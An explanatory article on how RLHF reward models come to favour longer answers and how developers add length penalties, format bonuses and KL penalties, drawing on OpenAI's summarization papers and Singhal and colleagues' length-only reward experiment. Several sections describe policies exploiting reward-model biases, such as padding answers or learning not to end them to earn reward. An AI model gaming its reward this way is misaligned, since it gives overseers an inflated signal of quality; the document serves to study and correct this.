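# Length penalties and format bonuses added to learned reward models

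## How a preference-trained reward works and where a length rule enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a single score. The language model, called the policy, is then trained to produce answers that score highly. The method became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one of several stages in what developers call post-training (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

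In practice, RLHF still involves some hand-written reward terms, although textbooks tend to present it as the alternative to reward engineering, which means designing the reward by hand by choosing its terms and their weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes RLHF as a method that "replaces hand-written reward functions with learned preference models". Reward models tend to score longer answers higher even when the extra length adds no value, which researchers call length bias. Many developers respond with a length penalty, a hand-written term that lowers the reward as an answer grows longer. Some also add a format bonus, a hand-written reward for following a fixed format, such as required tags or numbered steps. The placement and size of these terms determine how much of the resulting behaviour comes from the people who wrote them rather than the people whose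 comparisons of answers trained the reward model.

### From comparisons to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave hired labellers a Reddit post and two summaries of it and asked which summary was better. Their released dataset contains 64,832 such comparisons. The judgements were noisy. On one subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Not all preference datasets rely on hired labellers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. The preferences came from human labels in one, from upvotes on StackExchange answers in another, and from prompting a language model to write a better and a worse answer in the third.

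A comparison records which answer won and nothing about why. To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden strength and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make this loss small:

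loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose an answer of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) scores 1.0 and an answer of 300 tokens to the same prompt scores 1.6. The gap of 0.6 corresponds to a prediction that labellers would pick the long answer about 65% of the time. The loss is 0.44 if the labeller picked the long answer and 1.04 if the labeller picked the short one, in which case the update narrows the gap.

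The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to both changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The scale does have a unit, because each extra point of reward adds one to the log-odds of winning a comparison, which is the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.

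### Training against the score

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the policy and compares their rewards with the predictions of a separate value network. It makes the tokens of answers that score higher than predicted more likely and the tokens of other answers less likely. It clips each update, so a token no longer contributes once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction.

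Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value network and samples a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes an answer's tokens more likely if this value is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Either algorithm will find whatever the reward model overrates. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized lightly, labellers liked the summaries better. When they optimized hard, quality fell, until the score and the labellers' preferences ran in opposite directions. The standard brake is the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of its starting model:

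R = r − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the KL penalty holds the policy near the reference model, and Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs. PPO setups traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward, while standard GRPO puts it in the loss.

Best-of-N needs no further training of the policy. The developer samples N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Stiennon and colleagues give the method's KL distance from the starting model as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for 8 samples and 5.2 for 512. Their two final PPO policies had KL distances of 14 and 18.

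### Where a rule about length can enter

A length rule can enter before anyone writes a reward formula, through the labellers' instructions or the selection of data. Stiennon and colleagues described a good summary under six headings and told labellers to give more weight to the higher ones. "Concise" came fifth, below essence, clarity, accuracy and purpose. The same team kept only posts whose human-written summary ran to between 24 and 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on quality. That filter doesn't appear in the reward, but it narrows the range of lengths in the task. Singhal and colleagues tried a more direct method, balancing the preference pairs so that for any given difference in length the longer answer won as often as it lost.

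Other rules change how the reward model is trained. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) is one of many attempts to train a reward model whose scores depend less on length. The bluntest option leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the total reward instead. One baseline in the paper subtracts 0.001 times the answer's length from the score during PPO. A format bonus is added to the score at the same point.

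A length rule can also enter, less obviously, through the training loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, says that one common kind of length growth can be fixed by changing how the loss averages over tokens, without changing the reward. If every token in a batch counts equally, a good 300-token answer has three times as much influence on the policy as a good 100-token answer. The guide recommends averaging within each answer first and then across answers, with a hard cap on length as a backstop. This method has its own length bias, because each token of a bad 300-token answer gets a third of the correction that a token of a bad 100-token answer gets.

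A length rule in the evaluation changes the reported result but not the model. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons with two inputs, the policy that wrote each summary and the log of the ratio of the lengths. They then set the length input to zero to represent equal lengths. The preference for their summaries over the human-written ones dropped by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65% for their largest model. Chat benchmarks later adopted this kind of correction. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a gain from 0.94 to 0.98 in one automated benchmark's agreement with the Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers.

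### What the rule is supposed to fix

Developers reach for these rules for at least three reasons, and it is easy to run them together.

The reward model may mispredict what its own labellers prefer. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then had other people and the reward model compare the versions before and after. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model preferred the edited version about as often as people did, 89.2% of the time against 88.6%. When the edit made it shorter, the model preferred the edited version less often than people did, 66.0% against 76.2%. (The paper's main text gives a wider gap, 62.6% against 76.4%.) Five years later, the lowest correlation between score and length that any method reached in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* was still 0.468, though some of that correlation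 may exist because longer responses are sometimes better.

Labellers may also favour length in a way they would not defend on reflection. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it attributed the model's wordiness partly to trainers who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive" and partly to over-optimization of the reward, so the two explanations were given together from the start.

This fault is hard to prove, because people can have good reasons for preferring longer text. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that thorough explanations with evidence usually deserve their higher ratings, and that users sometimes ask for length. In a study of news summaries by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers rated an article's first three sentences (475 characters on average) at 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summary (314 characters) at 5.54. Adjusting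 for length lowered the 6.23 to 5.68, which removed most of the gap. But the researchers also read a sample of 143 comparisons and found the labellers' verdicts reasonable in the 20 that most strongly favoured the opening sentences. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

Preference labels also leave out some considerations, such as cost, since labellers don't pay to generate the answers they compare. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that RLHF with plain GRPO increased the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343 on a chat benchmark. Even if labellers liked every added paragraph, the developer would pay for twice as many tokens. Much of the added length was probably unnecessary, since the paper's own method raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to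 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens.

### The coefficient as a price

For a given reward and a given β, the policy that does best on reward minus KL penalty has a known form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

optimal probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but the formula gives the direction and rough size of each term's effect.

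If the two answers from before are equally likely at the start and β is 0.5, the short one gets a weight of exp(1.0 / 0.5), about 7.4, and the long one gets exp(1.6 / 0.5), about 24.5. The optimal policy therefore gives the long answer about 77% of the time, although the reward model predicted that only 65% of labellers would choose it. A β below 1 makes the policy choose the majority's preferred answer more often than labellers would. At the 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the long answer's share would pass 99.99%.

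Now subtract 0.4 points per 100 tokens. The short answer loses 0.4 and the long one loses 1.2.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Short answer's reward | Long answer's reward | Share of the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% |

The break-even penalty is 0.3 per 100 tokens, because the long answer scores 0.6 higher and has 200 extra tokens. β determines how sharply the policy shifts from the long answer to the short one around that penalty, but it doesn't change the break-even point when both answers start with equal probability. With β at 0.05, a penalty of 0.4 would leave the long answer with a probability of about 2%.

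So the coefficient is a price for tokens in units of reward. Since those units are log-odds, the price also translates into votes. At 0.4 per 100 tokens, an answer that is 200 tokens longer has to win about 69% of comparisons to hold its own, and this one wins 65%. The translation fails once someone rescales the scores, which is why prices from different papers are hard to compare. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, charge 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, ten or twenty times the price in the example, but against a different reward model with its own spread of scores. Singhal and colleagues tied their price to that spread. Their formula is

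R′ = R + (1 − length / N) × s

where N is a maximum length and s is a running average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch. Multiplied out, it is a flat bonus of s and a charge of s/N per token.

All these formulas penalize length the same way on every prompt. In the example, 200 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.8 whether the user wants the name of a capital city or a proof. If the goal is to save money, that seems about right, since the developer pays for tokens on every prompt. If the goal is to correct a reward model that overrates length, a uniform penalty is right only if the model overrates each extra token by the same amount on every prompt, and there is little reason to expect that. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative for problems with checkable answers, which it credits to Arora and Zanette. Their rule penalizes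 only correct answers and measures each one's length against the mean and standard deviation of correct answers to the same prompt, so the answers to a hard problem aren't penalized more just because the problem needs a long solution.

### Why a length penalty changes the goal

If the developer instead adds 5 points to every answer to this prompt, both weights and Z grow by the same factor, and the long answer's share stays at 77%. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two rewards have the same optimal policy if their difference depends only on the prompt. The flat bonus in Singhal and colleagues' formula therefore doesn't change the optimal policy; only the per-token penalty does. GRPO subtracts the average score, so a constant bonus cancels in the update. The scores 1.0 and 1.6 lie 0.3 below and 0.3 above their average with or without the extra 5 points. The penalty of 0.4 per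 100 tokens, by contrast, puts the short answer 0.1 above the average and the long one 0.1 below, which reverses the direction of the update.

Papers often call length penalties "reward shaping", which is a little unfortunate, because the term has an older meaning: extra rewards that help a learner reach the same goal faster. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the label for length terms and warns that it does not mean shaping in the general sense. The classic result on the general sense comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Attach any number Φ, a potential, to each state of the task, and pay the learner

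F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

at each step, where γ is the discount on future rewards. The best policy stays the best. Any other kind of addition, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may change it unless one knows more about the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, recalls what can go wrong: Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a bicycle for driving towards a goal, charged it nothing for driving away, and got an agent that rode in circles. Potential-based payments cannot do this, since every gain on the way out is a loss on the way back. Wiewiora (2011) proved that they produce the same updates as starting the learner with different initial estimates of value, so they amount to a head start.

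A per-token penalty fits the form of potential-based shaping except at the end of the answer. Let the potential be −0.004 times the number of tokens written so far. Each new token then changes it by −0.004, which is exactly the penalty of 0.4 per 100 tokens. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that over a finite episode without discounting, shaping changes the total reward by the final potential minus the starting one. The starting potential is the same whatever the learner does, but the final one depends on its actions, so the final potential must be zero to keep the best policy unchanged. For the two answers, that would mean adding back the whole penalty at the last token, 1.2 points for the long answer and 0.4 for the short one, which would restore the 77%.

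Nothing later in the reward cancels a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues make the same point for the usual simplification that treats a whole answer as one action. In that setting, potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't change which answer is best, whereas a correction aimed at a single feature such as length breaks this invariance. With a penalty of 0.2 per 100 tokens, the long answer would have kept 60% of the probability, and at 0.4 it keeps 40%. The labellers' comparisons are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of coefficient decides which answer is more probable.

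## Fixed length rules in OpenAI's first text experiments, 2019 to 2021

OpenAI's researchers used hand-written length rules starting with their first paper on training language models with human preferences. Overlapping teams at the company published three such papers between 2019 and 2021. The first handled length in the reward, the second in the task and its evaluation, and the third in the labellers' instructions. Their method came from an earlier project on games and simulated robots, where researchers had faced a related problem because an agent can learn what the task is from when an episode ends.

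### Episode endings in games and robotics

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Both clips in a pair had the same length, so length could not sway the choice. In the standard robotics tasks, though, whole episodes vary in length because they end when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn from this that falling is bad without being told. The researchers wanted to see what agents could learn from comparisons alone, so they removed every ending that depended on the agent's behaviour.

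In the robotics tasks, they replaced these endings with a penalty that encouraged the robot to stay within the permitted range. They wrote the penalty by hand but didn't add it to the learned reward, so the agent had to learn it from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid endings and lost lives from the agent. When a program stood in for the human labellers, they had it penalise endings in every game except Pong. They gave human labellers a similar instruction, that a clip showing the agent dying is "definitely bad".

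Christiano and colleagues also removed a hand-written penalty for large torques from the robotics tasks, because a person watching a clip can't see torque. They were trying to limit the reward to what could be learned from the comparisons. The first language-model paper applied this rule less strictly.

### A fixed score of −1

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. In two of them the model continued a passage from a book, and labellers picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. In the other two it summarized news articles or Reddit posts. The reward had this form:

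R = r(text) if the text has a stopping point in the required window, and −1 otherwise

For continuations, which ran to 24 tokens, the stopping point was a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. For summaries, which could run to 75 tokens, it was a newline between tokens 55 and 75. A text without the required stopping point got a reward of −1, regardless of the reward model's score.

The researchers did this to make labelling easier, since it let them cut each text at a natural place before showing it to labellers. They called the full stop a "crude approximation" of the end of a sentence and chose it because it was simple to build into training. The labellers' written instructions did not mention length.

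This rule is closer to a format bonus with the sign reversed than to a length penalty, although the required format also sets a range of lengths. The rule treats summaries of 56 and 74 tokens alike, but a summary of 40 tokens fails.

A fixed score of −1 for breaking the rule puts strong pressure on the policy. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward model so that samples from the starting model had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which puts −1 one standard deviation below an average sample. For news summaries, they set β, the strength of the KL penalty, to 0.1. Under the formula for the optimal policy, the probability of an average summary that obeys the rule rises by a factor of exp(1 / 0.1), about 22,000, relative to one that breaks it. In a smaller experiment with a known reward, however, the researchers measured a significant gap between real training and the optimum. If the scores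 were roughly normally distributed, about one in six of the starting model's samples would also have scored below −1, and those texts would have received a higher score by breaking the rule.

The researchers applied the same rule to the samples they sent to labellers, discarding any that broke it and drawing again, so the reward model's comparisons included no texts outside the window. The longest summary in a comparison could be at most 36% longer than the shortest (75 tokens against 55), which gave labellers little opportunity to show a preference for length and the reward model little opportunity to learn one.

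The length rule made some of the results easier to trust. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the starting model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Length can explain little of this, since both models' continuations were 16 to 24 tokens long. Labellers judging descriptiveness had instructions to consider the quantity of physical detail as well as its vividness, which would probably have favoured longer continuations if the rule had allowed them.

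The rule did not control for length in comparisons with human-written summaries, because it required at least 55 tokens from the model but set no minimum for the posters. Labellers preferred the trained model's Reddit summaries to the original posters' summaries 96% of the time. The researchers found this worrying and attributed it largely to copying. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts, and labellers could work quickly if they mainly checked for copying. The difference in length requirements may also have contributed to the preference.

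In the continuation tasks, labellers' comparisons taught the model what mood or detail to aim for, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on another hand-written term, the KL penalty, to keep the text coherent and on topic. They adjusted β during training to hold the policy at a chosen KL distance from the starting model, 10 for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. A coding bug showed the penalty's effect when it reversed the learned reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. The policy learned to write sexually explicit text, which labellers had instructions to rate very low, but the text was still coherent.

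Developers still use fixed scores of this kind. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the "EOS (end-of-sequence) trick", which gives a large negative reward, such as −10, to any answer that reaches the length cap before it finishes. Lambert notes that length caps are common because they use hardware efficiently. He adds that a policy whose answers are regularly cut off can get unpredictable scores, because the reward model has not been trained to score unfinished text. A fixed score avoids relying on the reward model for these answers.

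### A limit on the task and a correction afterwards

A year after the GPT-2 experiments, Stiennon and colleagues wrote length into the definition of the task, which was to produce the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. They also kept only human-written reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. This and other filters on the summaries cut the dataset from 287,790 posts to 123,169. The supervised starting model learned from the smaller set, but reinforcement learning used the larger one because it needs no reference summaries. The length filter therefore affected which examples the policy first imitated and which human summaries it was later compared with.

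The researchers had noticed that their trained models tended to write close to the upper limit. They wanted the reference summaries to overlap in length with the models' summaries, so that they could adjust for length when comparing the two. They also scored the discarded summaries with their reward model. The scores were more than 0.5 points lower on average, which corresponds to about 1.6 times lower odds of winning a comparison. This is weak support for the filter, because the reward model favoured longer summaries and some of the discarded ones were short.

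The labellers themselves had a modest preference for longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues measured it on pairs of summaries from the same model, so that differences between models would not affect the result.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Labellers chose the longer | 6.7B reward model chose the longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 54.4% | 54.3% |
| 6.7B supervised | 56.9% | 60.3% |
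| 6.7B trained on human feedback | 55.8% | 59.8% |

The reward model matched the labellers' preference in the first row and exaggerated it in the other two, although each figure in the last row has an error of about 2 points.

Written out, the regression that the researchers used to correct their results for length amounts to

log-odds that A beats B = a(A) − a(B) + b × log(length of A / length of B)

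where a is a quality score for each policy and b measures how much length helps. The 5-point drop in the 6.7B model's win rate, from about 70% to about 65%, is a drop of 0.23 in log-odds. If the model's summaries had been 25% longer than the references, that drop would imply a b of about 1, and doubling a summary's length would double its odds of winning. By the same method, length explained about a third of the 6.7B model's advantage over supervised training.

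That third includes real improvements in quality. Labellers rated the trained models' summaries higher on every measure of quality, particularly coverage, which is how much of the post's important information a summary includes. Covering more usually takes more words, so setting the length term to zero removes credit for useful words as well as for padding. The researchers acknowledged that judging quality within the limit involved "an arbitrary decision about how to trade off summary length vs. coverage". The chat benchmarks that adopted the correction have the same ambiguity.

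The short summaries were a disadvantage when Stiennon and colleagues tried their Reddit-trained model on news articles. Its summaries averaged 175 characters and an overall rating of 5.25 out of 7, while those from T5, a model trained on news summaries, averaged 316 characters and 5.92. Among the Reddit-trained model's own summaries, each extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher, which suggested to the researchers that the model would do better if it wrote more. It had learned its usual length under a limit chosen for Reddit posts.

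### A token budget for each summary

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models to summarize whole novels. The model summarized passages of about 600 tokens, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. The researchers worried that if labellers preferred longer summaries, the model would again write as much as the limits allowed, so they had labellers ask "how good is this summary, given that it is X words long?" To compare a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, for example, labellers imagined that each had a budget equal to its length and chose the one that had used its budget better.

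With this instruction, Wu and colleagues found that length had no significant effect on summary quality and concluded that they did not need to control for it. They reported no coefficient and no comparison with labellers without the instruction, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the instruction and how much from the limited range of lengths.

If the instruction worked, labellers gave equal credit to a good 100-token summary and a good 200-token one, so their comparisons didn't train the reward model to prefer either length. Something else then had to determine how long the summaries were, most likely the example summaries that labellers wrote for the model to imitate before reinforcement learning. The researchers gave those writers suggested lengths ranging from roughly 100 to 200 tokens, with 20% leeway in either direction, so that the model would try summaries of different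 lengths. The KL penalty, with β at 0.02 in most runs, then discouraged the policy from moving far from what it had learned by imitation.

The researchers also capped summaries of passages at 128 tokens, those at the next level at 192, and all those above that at 384, a limit they raised from 192 partway through the project. Summaries rarely reached these limits, and the researchers cut off any excess before labellers saw it. But the final book summaries were too short for a fair test on BookSum, a benchmark whose reference summaries average 1,167 tokens. The researchers instead joined the summaries from one level below the top. The joined text averaged 719 tokens for the largest model trained on all levels.

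### Who decides the right length

Suppose a model writes two summaries of the same Reddit post, one of 30 tokens and one of 45, and the longer one adds a point that labellers find useful. Under Ziegler and colleagues' rule, both get −1 despite the extra point. Using this rule means assuming that designers can settle length before anyone judges quality, and that lengths inside the window need no further guidance.

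In Stiennon and colleagues' setup, labellers would probably choose the 45-token summary, and the policy would learn from these choices to write longer summaries, up to the limit. The regression, applied after training, would reduce the credit for that win in the published result, but the model would still write longer summaries.

Labellers following the instruction from Wu and colleagues would ask whether the extra 15 tokens were put to good use. If both summaries used their tokens equally well, labellers would have no clear preference, and the policy would have little reason to move away from the lengths it had learned from the examples. This assumes that people can judge how well a summary uses its space without judging how much it includes. It also leaves the typical length largely to whoever set the targets for the example writers.

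In all three projects the researchers set the outer limits on length themselves, and those limits could differ sharply even for the same task. Six people worked on both the 2019 and 2020 papers, which used the same source of Reddit posts and the same tokenizer. The 2019 rule required summaries of at least 55 tokens, while the 2020 task limited them to fewer than 48, so every summary that met the 2020 limit would have scored −1 under the 2019 rule.

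## The experiment that replaced the reward model with a length count

By 2023, most published work on RLHF for helpfulness reported that answers grew longer during training. Singhal and colleagues (October 2023, revised July 2024) asked how much of the apparent improvement came from length. In their most direct test, they removed the learned reward model and rewarded the policy for length alone. A simulated judge compared answers with the starting model's, and it preferred those from length-only training about as often as those from ordinary RLHF.

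### Three datasets and a simulated judge

Singhal and colleagues trained a separate reward model and policy for each of three preference datasets, using LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. They used 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions from WebGPT, 100,000 pairs of technical answers labeled using upvotes from Stack, and 40,000 pairs of machine-written chat replies from RLCD. The average answer has 169 tokens in WebGPT, 236 in Stack and 45 in RLCD.

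The researchers generated answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset and compared them using AlpacaFarm, a panel of 12 simulated annotators that runs on OpenAI models. The win rates therefore measure language models' judgements. AlpacaFarm's developers had shown that the panel agrees well with human judgements, but Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that both people and models such as GPT-4 may rate longer answers higher. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

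Ordinary PPO increased the average answer length on all three datasets, from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 58% of comparisons on WebGPT and Stack and in 63% on RLCD.

### Comparing answers of the same length

The average reward can rise during training because answers of a given length score better, or because the policy writes more answers at lengths that already scored well. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide. They measured the change in average reward within each bin and averaged these changes, giving more weight to bins with more answers. They then divided the result by the total increase in reward.

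Suppose short answers score 0 on average and long ones score 1, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8 although neither kind of answer has improved, so none of the gain comes from within length bins. If training also adds 0.1 to the average score of each kind, the total gain is 0.7, of which 0.1, or 14%, comes from within bins.

Only 2% of the gain in reward on WebGPT occurred within bins of similar length, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. When the researchers tripled the strength of the KL penalty, the shares were 15%, 19% and 57%, respectively. In those runs, the reward advantage of answers 40 tokens longer was often bigger than the gain PPO produced at a fixed length.

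Stack answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to raise the reward by writing more, which may explain part of the difference between datasets. Singhal and colleagues also think technical questions require the policy to learn features other than length.

The calculation doesn't separate padding from content. A longer answer may score higher because it includes a fact that the shorter one left out, and the bins would still count that gain as a shift in length. When a WebGPT question asked which of four mixtures a magnet can separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added several sentences of explanation, at least one of which was wrong.

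### A reward for length alone

To find out how far length could go on its own, Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with this reward:

R* = 1 − |length / N − 1|

Here N is a target length in tokens, which the researchers set to 156 for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is 1 at the target and falls by 1/N for every token above or below it. For WebGPT, a 78-token answer therefore gets 0.5 and a 156-token answer gets 1, whatever their content. The researchers kept the usual KL penalty.

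The experiment also capped WebGPT answers at 156 tokens during training. No answer could exceed the target length, so in practice each extra token increased the policy's reward.

The table shows how often each method beat the starting model, with the average answer length in brackets. The last two rows are controls.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
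| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 samples from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

In comparisons with the starting model, the length reward came within 2 points of the learned reward on every dataset, which is within sampling error. In direct comparisons with ordinary PPO, the length-trained answers won 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD, but only 43% on Stack, a statistically significant loss. Training on the learned reward apparently improved the Stack answers in some way that the comparison with the starting model didn't detect. This fits the bin test, where Stack had the largest gain at fixed length.

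In the Stack run, the starting model averaged 203 tokens, almost exactly the target of 200, yet the policy trained on the length reward averaged 252. The cap on length during training may explain this, although Singhal and colleagues give it as 216 tokens in one place and 256 in another. With a cap of 216, an unfinished answer would be cut off at 216 tokens and receive a reward of 0.92, slightly more than a finished answer of 180 tokens. The policy could then learn not to end its answers, which would continue past 216 tokens when the evaluation allowed 256.

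The length count worked even though 156 tokens of nonsense would have earned the maximum reward. Most of the quality probably came from the starting model, which developers had already fine-tuned on example answers, and from the KL penalty that kept the policy close to it. The starting model could already write fuller answers, and the reward only had to make them more common. Because this reward used no preference comparisons, it is harder to credit human feedback for similar gains under a learned reward model.

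### Controls for a judge that favours length

Singhal and colleagues checked whether the judge simply favoured longer answers, which would let any method that added length win. They sampled eight answers per prompt from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these answers were longer than those from the length-trained policy (141 tokens against 118) but won less often (48% against 56%). On RLCD, they were also longer (117 tokens against 98) and won less often (52% against 64%).

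The second control kept the length reward but removed the KL penalty. The answers grew to 167 tokens on WebGPT and 163 on RLCD, and their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have favoured both controls over the length-trained policy. But on Stack, all three methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of the time, so the Stack results can't separate the effect of training from the effect of length.

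The controls don't rule out a judge that favours length only when the text stays coherent. Both controls probably make the text less coherent, because the longest of eight random samples is more likely to ramble, and without a KL penalty nothing keeps the policy near fluent text. Such a judge would produce the same pattern on WebGPT and RLCD. The controls show that a simple preference for length doesn't explain the whole result, but part of the 56% and 64% may still come from the judge's bias.

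Singhal and colleagues didn't check their results with human evaluators. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) independently found length bias in reward models the same month, and their paper, *Loose lips sink ships*, includes a small human evaluation. They trained one policy with a reward model designed to ignore length and another with an ordinary reward model. The first policy wrote shorter answers and won 57% of comparisons with the second when human annotators judged, 61% when AlpacaFarm judged and 60% when GPT-4 judged. In this test, the simulated judge didn't favor longer answers more than people did.

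Shen and colleagues also trained a policy on a small scorer meant to capture length and other simple patterns. On one set of prompts, the policy's answers were 33% longer than the starting model's, compared with 34% for ordinary PPO. According to a standard LLaMA reward model, the policy achieved about four-fifths of ordinary PPO's gain, but a separate reward model built on GPT-J rated its answers below the starting model's. A crude reward can therefore seem to reproduce RLHF's gains under one scorer and fail under another, which is a reason to be cautious about results from a single simulated judge.

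### Penalties during PPO

Singhal and colleagues next tried to get the benefits of RLHF without the extra length. One method was their penalty of s/N per token, where s is the running standard deviation of the reward. They set N to the starting model's average length, about 100 tokens on WebGPT, 200 on Stack and 50 on RLCD. An extra 100 tokens therefore lowered the reward by one standard deviation on WebGPT, half of one on Stack and two on RLCD.

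On WebGPT and Stack the runs failed to converge, meaning the reward didn't increase during training. Several variants, including a penalty that applied only past a threshold, failed in similar ways. On RLCD the penalty shortened answers to an average of 72 tokens, instead of 94, but they won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. If the judge somewhat favours longer answers, part of that loss may come from this bias rather than from worse answers.

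The failure on WebGPT fits the bin test. If almost all of the available reward comes from writing more, a policy that can't increase its reward through length has little left to learn. The result on Stack is harder to explain, because more than half of the gain there occurred at a fixed length.

The other changes to PPO had mixed results:

| Change to PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
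| Length penalty | failed | failed | 44% (72 tokens) |
| Tripled KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| No training on answers past a length threshold | 48% (127) | failed | failed |
| Standardized reward | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |

The percentages are win rates against ordinary PPO. Every run that converged still produced longer answers than the starting model and had a lower reward than ordinary PPO.

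The last row shows that standardizing the reward can shorten answers without any rule about length. The researchers subtracted a running average from the reward and divided the result by a running standard deviation, which other developers had recommended to make training more stable. This changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty. On WebGPT, it cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128. The judge was almost evenly split between the two versions, so most of the extra 100 tokens had apparently added nothing that the judge valued.

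The convergence failures probably come from these reward models and settings more than from a general problem with length penalties. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, describes a run with a linear length penalty and a newer open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. That run was stable enough for the developers to release one of its checkpoints as their final model. They also ran this stage last to limit how long the policy could exploit the learned reward.

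### How the reward models came to favour length

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. A rule that always picks the longer answer would agree with 55.7% of the labels on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models favoured longer answers much more strongly. Singhal and colleagues found that the within-prompt correlation, which is the correlation of reward with length among answers to the same prompt, was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

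To see how a small skew became a strong preference, they trained reward models for five passes through the data. After each pass except the first, they recorded the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in every pair. For most pairs the average gap stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from them. The models scored the preferred answer much higher in a small set of easy pairs, and in most of these it was the longer answer. In some other pairs the models scored the rejected answer much higher, and there the preferred answer was usually the shorter one. This suggests that the models learned a rule about length from the easy pairs and applied it where it didn't hold.

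Accuracy figures can hide a reward model's reliance on length. The WebGPT reward model picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of test pairs, but always choosing the longer answer would have achieved most of that accuracy. A larger reward model, based on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, was only slightly more accurate.

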